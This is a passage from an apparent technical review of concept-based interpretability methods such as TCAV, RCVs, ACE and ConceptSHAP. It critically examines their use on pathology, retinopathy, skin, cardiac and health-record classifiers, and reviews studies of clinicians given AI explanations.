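Graziani and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet101, pretrained to classify everyday photographs, on more than 40,000 patches from Camelyon16 and Camelyon17, two collections of lymph node slides on which annotators had marked the tumours. The network classified 92.43% of the validation patches correctly. Its error rate was nearly six times that of a leading system with 98.7% accuracy, though the team describes its result as just below that figure.

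The Camelyon patches had no outlines around the nuclei, so the team measured nuclei and fitted the RCVs on 300 breast tissue patches with hand-drawn outlines from another collection. They then calculated the sensitivities on 300 patches from Camelyon17.

Contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so higher contrast tended to raise the tumour probability. The strongest result was for texture correlation, which had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so higher correlation shifted predictions towards "non-tumour". Eccentricity and the Euler number had Br scores close to zero.

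The team repeated the calculation 30 times and tested whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5 and the average Br from 0. The table shows the p-values and the Pearson correlation between each measurement and the network's output, as rounded in Graziani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretability of Deep Learning for Medical Image Classification* (2021).

| Measurement | Pearson correlation with output | p-value, TCAV | p-value, Br |
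|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Texture correlation | −0.3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| ASM | −0.2 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Area | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Eccentricity | −0.1 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Euler number | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The Euler number illustrates an advantage of Br over TCAV. The regression could not predict it from the activations, so its RCV was probably close to a random direction. TCAV still gave it a p-value of 0.01, which was the team's threshold, but its Br was about zero because Br is multiplied by R². The regression's failure is unsurprising, because a nucleus filled in from its outline normally has no holes, so its Euler number is almost always 1 and there is little variation to predict.

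The Pearson correlations give some idea of the size of an effect, which these p-values don't measure. The correlation for contrast was 0.41 before rounding, so a linear relation with contrast accounts for about 17% (0.41²) of the variation in the output.

*Concept attribution* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2020) reports new scores for the same task, and the texture results hardly changed. Contrast had a TCAV score of 0.72 and a Br of 0.27, ASM had 0.05 and −0.53, and texture correlation had 0.01 and −1. All three suggest that unevenly textured nuclei push the output towards "tumour".

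The result for area is harder to interpret because its two scores conflict. Enlarged nuclei are one of the signs of a tumour that pathologists look for, but the TCAV score was 0.34, so a step towards larger nuclei lowered the tumour probability in about two thirds of the patches. Br was 0.10, so the average effect was still slightly positive, presumably because a few patches had large positive sensitivities.

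### Tumour detection and tumour grading

The network in the 2018 paper only detects whether a patch contains tumour tissue, although the abstract describes the application as breast cancer grading. Grading ranks tumours by how abnormal they look, and a network can detect a tumour without any information about its grade.

A healthy lymph node consists mostly of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell with small, round nuclei. Breast cancer cells that have spread to the node come from a different tissue and look different from lymphocytes, even when their nuclei vary little from one another. The network may therefore use texture to tell breast cells from lymphocytes, which would be a sensible way to find a tumour but has little to do with pleomorphism.

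Another reason for doubt is that the concept examples show breast tissue, whereas the classifier's patches show lymph nodes. Ramaswamy and colleagues found, using photographs of rooms and landscapes, that the direction for a concept can change almost completely from one image collection to another. The breast patches also lacked tumour labels, so the team could not check whether contrast was higher in tumours.

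### Does R² come from new patches?

The first layer of ResNet101 produces 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 activations for a patch of 224 by 224 pixels. In such a large space, least squares can fit any 300 measurements exactly, just as a flat boundary can separate almost any two small sets of pictures. R² would therefore be 1 on the patches used for the fit.

It is not entirely clear how the team avoided this problem. In 2018, Graziani and colleagues wrote that they computed R² for all the concept patches, which sounds as if they used the same patches for fitting and testing. In 2020, they described R² as a measure of performance on unseen data. The reported values mostly support the later description. With all the activations, R² for area and the three texture measures was between 0.26 and 0.50, depending on the layer, which is too low for a test on the patches used for fitting.

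Even a test on new patches can give overly optimistic results if they come from the same slides, because patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scanner. Neither paper reports how many slides the 300 patches came from or how the team divided them.

The 2020 paper reduces the number of activations by keeping only the average or the maximum of each unit's map, which also makes the direction independent of where the nuclei are in the patch. In a late layer, taking the maximum raised R² from 0.43–0.50 to 0.60–0.70. In early layers it often lowered R², and taking the average reduced R² to zero in the first layer. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, brought small further gains in the late layers.

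The paper also reports an adjusted R², which corrects for the number of weights. For the first layer, using the maximum of each of the 64 units, the correction reduced R² from 0.34 to 0.16 for area and from 0.24 to 0.04 for contrast. The correction is meant for an R² computed on the same data used to fit the weights. If the 0.24 was computed that way, it is hardly better than chance, because fitting 64 weights to 300 random numbers would give an R² of about 0.21.

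A simple control is to fit the RCVs to random measurements. Graziani and colleagues did this for a network that recognises handwritten digits, and R² was zero or negative, as it should be. They don't report the same control for the tumour network.

The late-layer results are still reasonable evidence that the network encodes nuclear texture. However, the network may have acquired much of this ability from everyday photographs, before its training on tissue, and it could encode texture without using it to find tumours.

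### Stain, scanner and overlapping measurements

Tissue is nearly transparent until a laboratory stains it, and laboratories differ in their stains and scanners. A stronger stain could increase the contrast inside the nuclei. If the strongly stained slides in the training data also contained more tumour patches, the network might learn to rely on the stain. The RCV for contrast could then have positive sensitivities even if the network did not use nuclear texture.

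Graziani and colleagues tried to prevent this by standardising the colours of the slides and randomly varying brightness and colour during training. Some dependence on the source of the slides probably remained. The ResNet101 in Graziani's thesis was trained on patches from four medical centres and tested on patches from a fifth, where its AUC was only 0.70. The AUC is the probability that a random tumour patch gets a higher score than a random normal patch, so guessing would give 0.5. The low value shows that much of what the network had learned did not carry over to another centre, though it doesn't prove that stain was the cause.

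The method could help investigate this, because colour is also measurable. The 2020 paper gives "changes in colour do not influence the classification" as an example of an expectation an analyst could check, but it reports no colour score for the tumour network.

The measurements can also overlap. In the digit experiment, where the network classified digits as zeros or ones, the RCVs for eccentricity and perimeter were 174 degrees apart, almost exact opposites, and their Br scores were 0.92 and −0.92. These two scores contain the same information, and neither shows which property the network used. The three texture measures for nuclei all come from the same pixel pairs, so they probably overlap too, and their agreement is weaker support than three independent results would be. Graziani acknowledges the problem in her thesis and recommends checking the angles between RCVs, but gives no angles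 for the nuclei.

She also writes that the scores describe only correlations, and suggests the causal concept effect for future work. For nuclei, that would mean editing a patch to change only the texture inside the nuclei, then comparing the network's outputs before and after.

### Agreement with pathologists

Graziani and colleagues support their conclusion by noting that it agrees with the Nottingham system, in which dark nuclei are a sign of abnormality. Their explanation is plausible for this reason, but may still be wrong about the network.

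*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) uses separate terms for these two qualities. An explanation has causal validity if changing the feature it highlights changes the model's prediction. It has causability if it helps a pathologist form a useful and medically sound understanding. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and the Nottingham system can support only causability.

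The agreement is limited support even for plausibility. The nuclear measurements came from the Nottingham criteria, so almost any high-scoring measurement would have seemed to confirm the criteria. The results also only partly agree with them, since the scores for size were contradictory and the regression could not recover eccentricity, the main measure of shape.

Another experiment in the thesis comes closer to testing causal validity, although it concerns whole nuclei instead of their texture. Graziani used LIME, a method that blacks out random combinations of regions in a picture and fits a linear model to the changes in the output. She used the outlines of the nuclei as regions and tested a different tumour network, an Inception V3. Cancerous nuclei had an average weight of 0.022, compared with −0.018 for the background, and the weights were almost zero in an untrained network. So cancerous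 nuclei seem to raise this network's tumour score. But the weights varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05. Innani and colleagues also warn that blacked-out tissue looks unlike anything on a real slide and can distort such results.

Graziani also surveyed six pathologists. Four said that seeing which areas a model used would increase their confidence in it, but after looking at the maps based on outlined nuclei, only two said their confidence had increased. Such expectations are therefore a poor substitute for a test. Three expected explanations in terms of nuclear pleomorphism to increase their confidence, but they never saw any, because the software's RCV feature was still under development. The survey gives no evidence that RCVs help doctors, and the 2020 paper also leaves user tests to future work, although its subtitle refers to explaining decisions to physicians.

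### Training a network on the measurements

If nuclear measurements are useful for diagnosis, one could train a network to use them. *Learning Interpretable Microscopic Features of Tumor by Multi-task Adversarial CNNs Improves Generalization* (Graziani, Otálora and colleagues, 2020) trains an Inception V3 to predict both nuclear measurements and the presence of a tumour. Another output predicts which medical centre a slide came from, with its training signal reversed to make the network discard information about the centre. The best average AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.86 without the extra tasks.

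The thesis gives more detailed results, including a control in which the extra task was to predict random numbers.

| Extra task | AUC, internal test set | AUC, external test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.819 | 0.868 |
| Number of nuclei | 0.836 | 0.890 |
| Area of nuclei | 0.834 | 0.871 |
| Image contrast | 0.835 | 0.876 |
| Random numbers | 0.834 | 0.879 |

Graziani concludes that the chosen tasks are more relevant than random numbers. The table supports this only for the number of nuclei, and even there the difference on the external set is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.03 between runs with random numbers. Random numbers did about as well as area and contrast. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having any extra task, which can keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Contrast in this experiment was also computed from the whole image, so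 it no longer measured nuclear texture.

The best model across both test sets combined the number of nuclei with the reversed prediction of the centre. Its AUC was 0.824, compared with 0.79 for the plain network and 0.819 for the one trained on random numbers. But its R² for the number of nuclei was −0.63, so it predicted the count less accurately than always guessing the average would. The improvement therefore can't have come from learning to count nuclei.

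Another application in the thesis gives clearer results. Photographers stand at varying distances from their subjects, so a network trained on everyday photographs learns to ignore an object's size, but size carries medical information in microscopy. Graziani fitted RCVs to the share of a photograph that an object fills and found that the last layers lost this information. Fits to shuffled measurements and to an untrained network were much worse. The texture study lacks controls of this kind. She then removed the layers after the one that best predicted size and retrained the networks to estimate the area of nuclei. The average error fell from 82 to 55 pixels in Inception V3 and from 70 to 55 in ResNet-50.

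This evidence is useful because it measures performance on a task with known answers. The thesis compares the shortened networks only with complete ones, so removing a different number of layers might have worked just as well.

### Predefined concepts in pathology in 2026

Innani and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies of explanations in computational pathology, the computer analysis of digitised tissue slides. Most of the research produces visual explanations such as heat maps. Concept methods remain underused, and the review describes TCAV as "largely research-focused".

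The main obstacle is the work of labelling. Experts have to mark structures such as glands or dead tissue, and they often disagree. Measured concepts avoid part of this work, because a program can outline the nuclei and calculate their texture. But errors in the outlines cause errors in the concept, and many of the structures pathologists look for have no agreed formula.

The review recommends testing TCAV on several layers, with several sets of examples from different hospitals and scanners, and including concepts that should not matter. For explanations in general, it recommends changing the tissue in realistic ways, such as blurring it or varying the stain, and measuring the effect on the prediction. The 2018 nuclei study compared R² across layers, and its two unstable measurements served as a partial control. It did not compare concept examples from different hospitals or alter any tissue.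 Few studies yet test causal influence, medical concepts and consistency across hospitals together.

Regulators have approved some AI tools for detecting cancer on slides, but the review notes that the American and European frameworks don't specify how much evidence about explanations a developer must provide. Experts also disagree about whether explanations are necessary. A panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology classified accuracy and performance on new data as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only as recommended. Innani and colleagues argue that the need for an explanation depends on the risk of the decision.

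Newer systems can define concepts in words. *GECKO* (Kapse, 2025) compares each patch of a slide with written descriptions of pathology concepts and uses the similarities to train a model of the whole slide. It outperformed earlier training methods across five tasks. Written descriptions remove the need for example patches or a formula, but the concept's meaning then depends on how well the underlying model connects words with tissue. Innani and colleagues caution that models linking images and text mainly describe what a picture contains and do not reveal which features led to a particular prediction.

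## Diagnostic signs as concepts in eye, skin and heart images

Doctors diagnose many diseases from established signs, such as small haemorrhages in the retina or irregular streaks in a mole. These signs make convenient concepts because specialists have already defined them and some image collections include labels for them. An analyst can compare a classifier's concept scores with medical criteria.

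In such a comparison, the classifier may respond to the same signs as doctors, to different signs and be wrong, or to different signs that carry information doctors have overlooked. To tell an error from a discovery, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from the doctors' diagnostic criteria.

### Grades of diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the back of the eye. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (Storås and Sundgaard, 2023) summarises the criteria. An eye has grade 1 if its only abnormality is microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the vessels. Grade 2 covers everything between grades 1 and 3. Many haemorrhages in every quadrant or beaded veins in at least two quadrants indicate grade 3, and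 new blood vessels indicate grade 4.

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to an existing network that predicts these grades, and discussed the results with one medical expert. They show the scores only in a chart and don't state how many example pictures they used. According to *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), the diagnostic concepts for grade 4 were laser scars, bleeding in front of the retina or inside the eye, and new vessels with fibrous tissue. All scored high, while beaded veins, used as the irrelevant concept, scored low.

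Beaded veins are a good control because they are a sign of grade 3. Their low score suggests that the network does not treat every sign of serious disease as a sign of grade 4. However, Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs for the diagnostic signs, so each sign's score depends on which other signs they included. Agreement with doctors can also be less useful than it sounds. The laser scars, for example, come from a treatment for advanced retinopathy, so a network that relies on them recognises patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed.

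Microaneurysms scored high for grade 1, as expected. A concept abbreviated as HMA, probably haemorrhages together with microaneurysms, also scored high, although it is more common in grade 2. The network often misclassified grade 1 eyes as grade 2, which Kim and colleagues consider consistent with the high HMA score. The expert said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight for grade 1.

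The scores Kim and colleagues report don't establish that HMA explains the errors. A step towards HMA raises the grade 1 score, which on its own would make the network more likely to predict grade 1. HMA can explain the errors only if it raises the grade 2 score even more, but the paper gives scores only for grades 1 and 4. If HMA does raise the grade 2 score more, the expert's correction could cause more of these errors, because lowering the grade 1 score of eyes with HMA would push more of them into grade 2.

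In the full version of their paper, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) report training a DenseNet-121 on photographs from four collections. It graded 81.2% of the test photographs correctly, but about 68% of the photographs in these collections have grade 0, which makes a high overall score easier to reach. Its average accuracy across the five grades was 62.3%.

Their concepts were six signs that annotators had outlined in public image collections. For each sign, they used 45 photographs with the sign and 20 different sets of 45 without it, and kept the other signs balanced. Microaneurysms scored highest for grade 1 and new vessels for grade 4, in line with the criteria. For grade 2, abnormal small vessels within the retina scored highest, although they usually indicate grade 3. The team found that several of the grade 2 photographs did contain such vessels. The network had also mistaken several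 grade 3 eyes for grade 2. The unexpected score may therefore reflect the labels, the network's errors or both.

The result for new vessels is based on only 45 examples, nearly all of the 49 photographs that had new vessels outlined, so any bias in them would affect every fit. New vessels also define grade 4, so their direction may partly represent whatever else grade 4 eyes have in common. The ranking stayed the same when the team removed the parts of each photograph far from the sign, but they kept at least 520 by 520 pixels, which was almost the whole picture for many low-resolution photographs.

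The other method in their comparison was a concept bottleneck model based on the six signs. It needed photographs labelled with both the signs and the grade, and only one collection, of 1,842 photographs, had both. Its accuracy was 24.8% on test photographs from all four collections. Storås and Sundgaard therefore prefer TCAV until larger labelled collections exist. Their preference rests on the classifiers' accuracy, since they compared the explanations only with published guidelines and left feedback from ophthalmologists to later work.

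### Dermatologists' criteria for melanoma

*On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020) examined a network that distinguishes melanomas, naevi (ordinary moles) and seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless growths). A laboratory at the University of Campinas had trained the network on 9,640 pictures. The concepts were signs that dermatologists look for through a magnifying instrument, such as irregular streaks, a blue-whitish veil or an uneven network of pigment.

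Labels for the signs came from two public collections. The larger, derm7pt, provided 823 pictures, including 96 of regular streaks and 237 of irregular ones. The other, PH², has only 200 pictures, and many directions fitted to it recognised their sign hardly better than chance.

Lucieri and colleagues also changed the significance test. They used skin pictures without the sign as the contrast, instead of random photographs, and repeated each fit 20 times on different samples. For a baseline, they randomly labelled 1,000 skin pictures, fitted a direction to them, and repeated this 50 times. A t-test then compared the two sets of scores. Because all the pictures show skin lesions, a direction can't pass merely by separating skin from everyday objects.

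The results for the derm7pt signs matched the textbooks. Regular structures raised the naevus score and lowered the melanoma score, while irregular structures and the blue-whitish veil did the opposite. The team, which included a dermatologist, concluded that the network uses the signs correctly.

The new test doesn't rule out that the network responds to other differences between melanomas and naevi instead of the diagnostic signs. All the derm7pt pictures used in the test show one or the other, and irregular signs are more common in melanomas. As with gender and white coats, the direction for irregular streaks may therefore point partly from naevus to melanoma. A network that recognised melanomas by their size alone could then produce the expected scores, and a comparison with directions fitted to random labels would not reveal the problem. Comparing melanomas with and without streaks would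 be a fairer test.

The results for the third class, seborrhoeic keratosis, make this explanation more plausible. Nearly all the signs of melanoma also raised the score for this class, although it is benign. Lucieri and colleagues cite a 2002 study that found dots, blue-grey areas and network-like structures in these growths, so the network may have learned a real link between the signs and keratosis. But a direction that leads away from naevi could also raise the scores of both other classes, regardless of the signs they show. The concept examples included no keratoses that could help decide between these two explanations.

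The directions themselves may also be unreliable. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) re-examines a skin-cancer study, and its melanoma experiment fits directions to signs from the same derm7pt collection. In that re-examination, some scores looked medically sensible although the directions were unreliable. Nicolson used a different network from Lucieri and colleagues, so the result does not refute theirs.

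### Measurements of the heart and breast

Cardiologists judge the heart partly by measurements such as the ejection fraction, the share of the left ventricle's blood that it pumps out with each beat. In *Global and Local Interpretability for Cardiac MRI Classification*, Clough, Oksuz and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network that detects coronary artery disease responds to such measurements. The network's input was 50 outlines of the heart during one beat, which a program had traced from MRI scans. Its AUC was 0.78 on 500 people who were not in the training data.

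The team calculated the measurements for another 5,000 people without the disease. For each concept, they used the 1,000 people with the highest values and the 1,000 with the lowest as the two sets of examples. Leaving out patients with the disease was a good choice, because the directions then could not simply separate the sick from the healthy, as the skin directions may have done.

| Concept | Test cases with positive sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
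|---|---|---|
| Low ejection fraction | 78.2% | 0.042 |
| Low peak ejection rate | 88.8% | 0.077 |
| Low peak filling rate | 99.6% | 0.156 |
| Low atrial peak filling rate | 58.2% | 0.005 |
| Uneven thickening of the heart wall | 63.4% | 0.016 |

The strongest concept was a low peak filling rate, which means the ventricle refills slowly. Its average sensitivity was almost four times that of a low ejection fraction. However, the first four measurements all come from the same curve of blood volume over time, so their directions probably overlap. Clough and colleagues also give no scores for random directions, so it is hard to judge whether 58% or 63% is meaningful.

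Clough and colleagues could check what a direction stood for more directly than most, because their model includes a decoder that turns its internal codes back into outlines. Moving one person's code towards "low peak ejection rate" visibly changed how the ventricle contracted. The model can't use anything outside the outlines, such as the appearance of the heart muscle. They also trained a version on the scans themselves, with an AUC of 0.81, but its decoded pictures were too blurred to interpret. They left clinicians' opinions to future work. *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model in the Application of Cardiac MRI* (2021) uses an algorithm to find the concepts instead of choosing them in advance.

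Researchers have described calcifications in mammograms using radiomic features, which software calculates from a scan. Like nuclei texture, these are continuous measurements. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) describes a way to score them, called Uniform unit Ball surface Sampling (UBS), that makes scores comparable across layers of different sizes. In a layer with *n* activations, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√*n* in size, which is 0.1 for 100 activations but only 0.003 for 100,000. A raw similarity of 0.1 is therefore ordinary in the smaller layer but unusually high in the larger one. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) also notes that UBS does not depend on the layer. Even with UBS, a feature could score high because it occurs alongside another.

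### Kidney injury in health records

Concepts can also describe what happens to a patient over time. In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) studied a network that uses hourly hospital records to predict kidney injury within the next 48 hours. With advice from clinicians, they defined concepts by rules for selecting patients. One concept was treatment with NSAIDs, painkillers that can harm the kidneys, and another was treatment with antibiotics, as a sign of infection. They matched the patients with and without each concept for age, length of stay and other characteristics, so that the directions would not represent those differences.

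The antibiotics concept influenced the predictions, while the effect of NSAIDs was small and less clear. The team also tested patients' sex as a concept, because an earlier model of the same design had been less accurate for women. No direction separated the records of men and women significantly better than chance. A poorly chosen time window or too varied a group of patients could have hidden the difference, so Mincu and colleagues rightly do not conclude that the network ignores sex. One clinician assessed the concepts and the results.

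### Agreement, error and discovery

Most of these results agreed with medical knowledge, partly because the researchers tested signs that doctors already use. Such tests can show that a network responds to a known sign, but not that it relies on something nobody listed. Yeh and colleagues point out that several concepts may be mildly related to a prediction while the most important one is still undiscovered. For example, a skin classifier that responds to irregular streaks might respond even more to a ruler in the picture. Mincu and colleagues add that analysts may keep adjusting the examples until the expected concept appears.

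Researchers need to know the right answer before they can call a disagreement an error. Kim and colleagues had the correct retinopathy grades, which showed that the network overestimated mild disease. The concept scores only suggested a possible cause.

The retinopathy studies could not have discovered a new diagnostic sign, because the known signs define the grades. A network that found a better predictor of blindness would have looked less accurate. A discovery was possible in principle for the heart and the kidneys, where the labels came from recorded diagnoses and blood tests. To show that the filling rate was a discovery, someone would have to check in new patients whether it predicts coronary disease even when the ejection fraction is normal. Clough and colleagues did not do this, and they treated the result as agreement with existing knowledge because the filling rate was already an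 established measurement.

### Clinicians who receive explanations

Explanations are supposed to help doctors follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and there is clear evidence that doctors need this help. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed patients before and after seeing a model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0% when the model was right and fell from 38.6% to 29.9% when it was wrong. Clinicians who had disagreed with the model adopted its answer in 39% of the cases where it was right and 30% of those where it was wrong, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

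Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured the effects of predictions and explanations separately. Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages, first without AI, then with a model's predictions, and finally with both predictions and explanations. The explanations were prototypes, which are parts of earlier images that the model matches to the new image, so the study did not test concept scores.

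| | No AI | Predictions | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |

Predictions clearly reduced the error. The only statistically significant effect of adding explanations was an increase in participants' confidence. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, explanations might have reduced the average error by as much as 7 days or increased it by 4. Participants also always saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

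The effect of explanations varied widely between participants, and some did worse with them than without. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the team measured beforehand, including experience, predicted who would benefit. Nicolson's thesis states that explanations can reduce trust and performance if they do not match how the user reasons. The published article, however, reports that the fall in trust was not statistically significant, and it offers the mismatch only as a hypothesis, based on comments from participants, some of whom found the explanations confusing.

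In a larger reader study, *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists assessed 300 cases, first alone and then, more than two weeks later, with a model's help. The model combined the image with each radiologist's own description of diagnostic signs, such as the lesion's shape and margin. It provided a probability of cancer, likely risk grades and a heat map. The radiologists detected 67.9% of the cancers alone and 74.0% with the model, while specificity hardly changed. The model alone detected 84.6%. Since the radiologists received all these outputs at once, the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions.

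Zhong and colleagues suggest that the radiologists used the model's output selectively and correctly, because they considered the heat map sensible in every case where they changed a risk grade. The changes only partly support this. For cancers, the radiologists raised the grade 151 times and lowered it 15 times. (The paper also gives the number raised as 175, but only 151 fits the total of 237 changes.) For benign lesions, they raised it 47 times and lowered it 24 times, so about two thirds of those changes were in the wrong direction, even though the radiologists had found the heat maps sensible.

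*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a system that shows which factors influenced its prediction. Kidney specialists and obstetricians who used it became significantly more confident, but not significantly more accurate. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. The review also found reports of clinicians relying too much on AI, especially when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

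The benefit may depend on who receives the explanation and what form it takes. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites one study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly. In another study it cites, radiologists did better with explanations of the features in the individual image than with general explanations based on prototypes. Only the scores for individual pictures helped in the zebra experiment, too.

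## Concepts found by an algorithm instead of named by a person

An analyst who uses TCAV can test only the concepts they think of, and people tend to test what they already expect. Someone who suspects that a basketball classifier relies on the ball can collect pictures of balls, but a high score for "ball" would not reveal that the players' shirts matter more. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou, Kim and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem by using an algorithm to pick the concepts out of the classifier's own pictures.

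They set three requirements for such a concept: meaningfulness, coherency and importance. A concept is meaningful if each example makes sense by itself and different people understand it the same way. A patch of fur may meet this requirement, but a single pixel doesn't. A concept is coherent if its examples look similar to each other and different from examples of other concepts. It is important if it is necessary for recognising the class correctly. People have to judge meaningfulness and coherency, but importance depends on the network, so a concept can be clear to people without being important for the classification.

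### Cutting up pictures and grouping the pieces

Ghorbani and colleagues' algorithm, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), needs a trained network and some pictures of one class. They used Inception V3 and 50 training pictures per class.

1. A program divides each picture into segments, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It does this three times, with 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures. Fifty pictures give up to 7,250 segments.
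2. ACE enlarges each segment to the size of a full picture, fills the empty space with grey, and records the network's activations in a late layer. It treats two segments as similar if their activations are close together.
3. A method called k-means sorts the segments into 25 clusters. It assigns each segment to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats. ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to each centre. It also drops very small clusters and those that come from only a few pictures.
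4. The segments in each remaining cluster serve as concept examples for a CAV, and ACE ranks the clusters by their TCAV scores.

Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van and forms a cluster. Grass from a single picture may also form a cluster, but ACE removes that cluster because it is not typical of the class.

The analyst no longer chooses the concepts, but ACE still has all the weaknesses of the TCAV score, which ignores the size of an effect. ACE also keeps at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments, so people see only the most typical examples in each cluster. Every concept has to be a patch of pixels, so the number of players on a court or the absence of a ball can't form a cluster.

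### Thirty people and the odd one out

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 randomly chosen classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. To test coherency, they asked 30 people to pick the image that did not belong in sets of six. The participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. Both results are so close to the maximum that the test can't show which kind of concept is more coherent.

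The team asked people which were more meaningful, four segments from one cluster or four random segments from the same class. People chose the cluster 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word, and on average about 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People saw that the segments belonged together but often disagreed about what they had in common, so the evidence that the clusters are meaningful is weaker than it would seem from the 95.6% alone.

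ACE sometimes returned clusters that made no sense to people, though never among the five most important concepts of a class. It also returned near-duplicates, such as separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny sea in one class, all with similarly high scores. The network may distinguish these surfaces, or k-means may have split one concept into three.

### Basketball jerseys

To test how important the concepts were, the team took 1,000 new pictures from the same 100 classes and assigned each segment to the nearest concept. With only the five most important concepts visible, the network recovered about 80% of its original accuracy. When they removed these five concepts instead, it misclassified more than 80% of the pictures it had previously got right. Some of those errors may have occurred because photographs with holes in them look unlike anything in the training data. The five concepts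 may also cover most of the object, which would explain why the network needs them.

Many of the rankings match common sense. The letters of the word "Police" were important for police vans, and the asphalt was not. For carousels, the lights mattered more than the seats. The most surprising result was for basketball, where the players' jerseys were more important than the ball. The team found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training pictures they looked at.

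Automatic discovery helped here because an analyst might well have tested the ball and never thought of the jerseys. The result doesn't prove that jerseys cause the prediction. Testing that would require comparing the same scene with the players in other clothes. The researchers also supplied the label "jersey", but a segment with that label may include a number, an arm or part of the court, and the network may respond to any of these.

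### Zebra skin on a blank picture

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the concepts alone are enough for a prediction. For each class, they made 100 images by placing examples of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 classes, including zebras and ocean liners, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Both results are far above the chance rate, which the paper gives as 0.001% but which should be 0.1% with 1,000 classes.

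The network therefore usually recognised scattered pieces of zebra skin as "zebra", even without the outline of an animal. This agrees with earlier findings that such networks rely heavily on texture and small local details. But not every piece was pure texture, because a segment covering a fifteenth of a photograph can contain a head or a leg. The lower success rates in many other classes also suggest that the arrangement of the parts often matters.

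It is harder to show that the concepts are sufficient in general, because they would also have to account for the pictures that the network classifies as something else.

### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure for this. They call it completeness:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance)

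To calculate completeness, the researchers split a picture into overlapping parts and measure how closely the activations for each part match each concept direction. A small additional network then approximately reconstructs the layer's activations from these scores alone, and the rest of the original network classifies the picture using the reconstruction. Suppose a network recognises 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 2%. If it reached 70% on the reconstructed activations, completeness would be (70 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 0.77.

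In the earlier coin example, where the output is 1 if the number of heads is odd, all three coins together have a completeness of 1, but any two have a completeness of 0. TCAV would miss all three coins because, in a smooth version of the model, a step towards heads raises the output for half of the inputs and lowers it for the other half, so each coin would score about 0.5.

To divide the credit among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. They call the result ConceptSHAP. For concept i among m concepts, it is

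sᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)]

Here η is completeness, and the sum runs over every set S of the other concepts. The score for concept i is the average rise in completeness when i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the concepts. A coin raises completeness only when both other coins are already there. The set of those two coins has a weight of 2! × 0! / 3! = 1/3, so each coin gets a third of the credit. The scores always add up to the completeness of the whole set, and a concept that never raises completeness gets zero.

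ConceptSHAP also handles duplicates better than TCAV. If "wavy sea" and "calm sea" contained the same information, and completeness was 0.6 with either or both, each would score 0.3 under ConceptSHAP, whereas both could score 1 under TCAV. The drawback is the amount of computation. The 53 concepts that Yeh and colleagues found for animal photographs have about nine quadrillion subsets, so analysts can only estimate the values.

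High completeness doesn't prove that the model uses the concepts. In the earlier example of the cats and dogs, the model ignores species, but species predicts its output 90% of the time. If the model's task is to name the animal's colour, the completeness of "species" is (90 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.8. This is possible because the additional network can learn any connection between the concepts and the correct answers.

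### Clear concepts that don't matter

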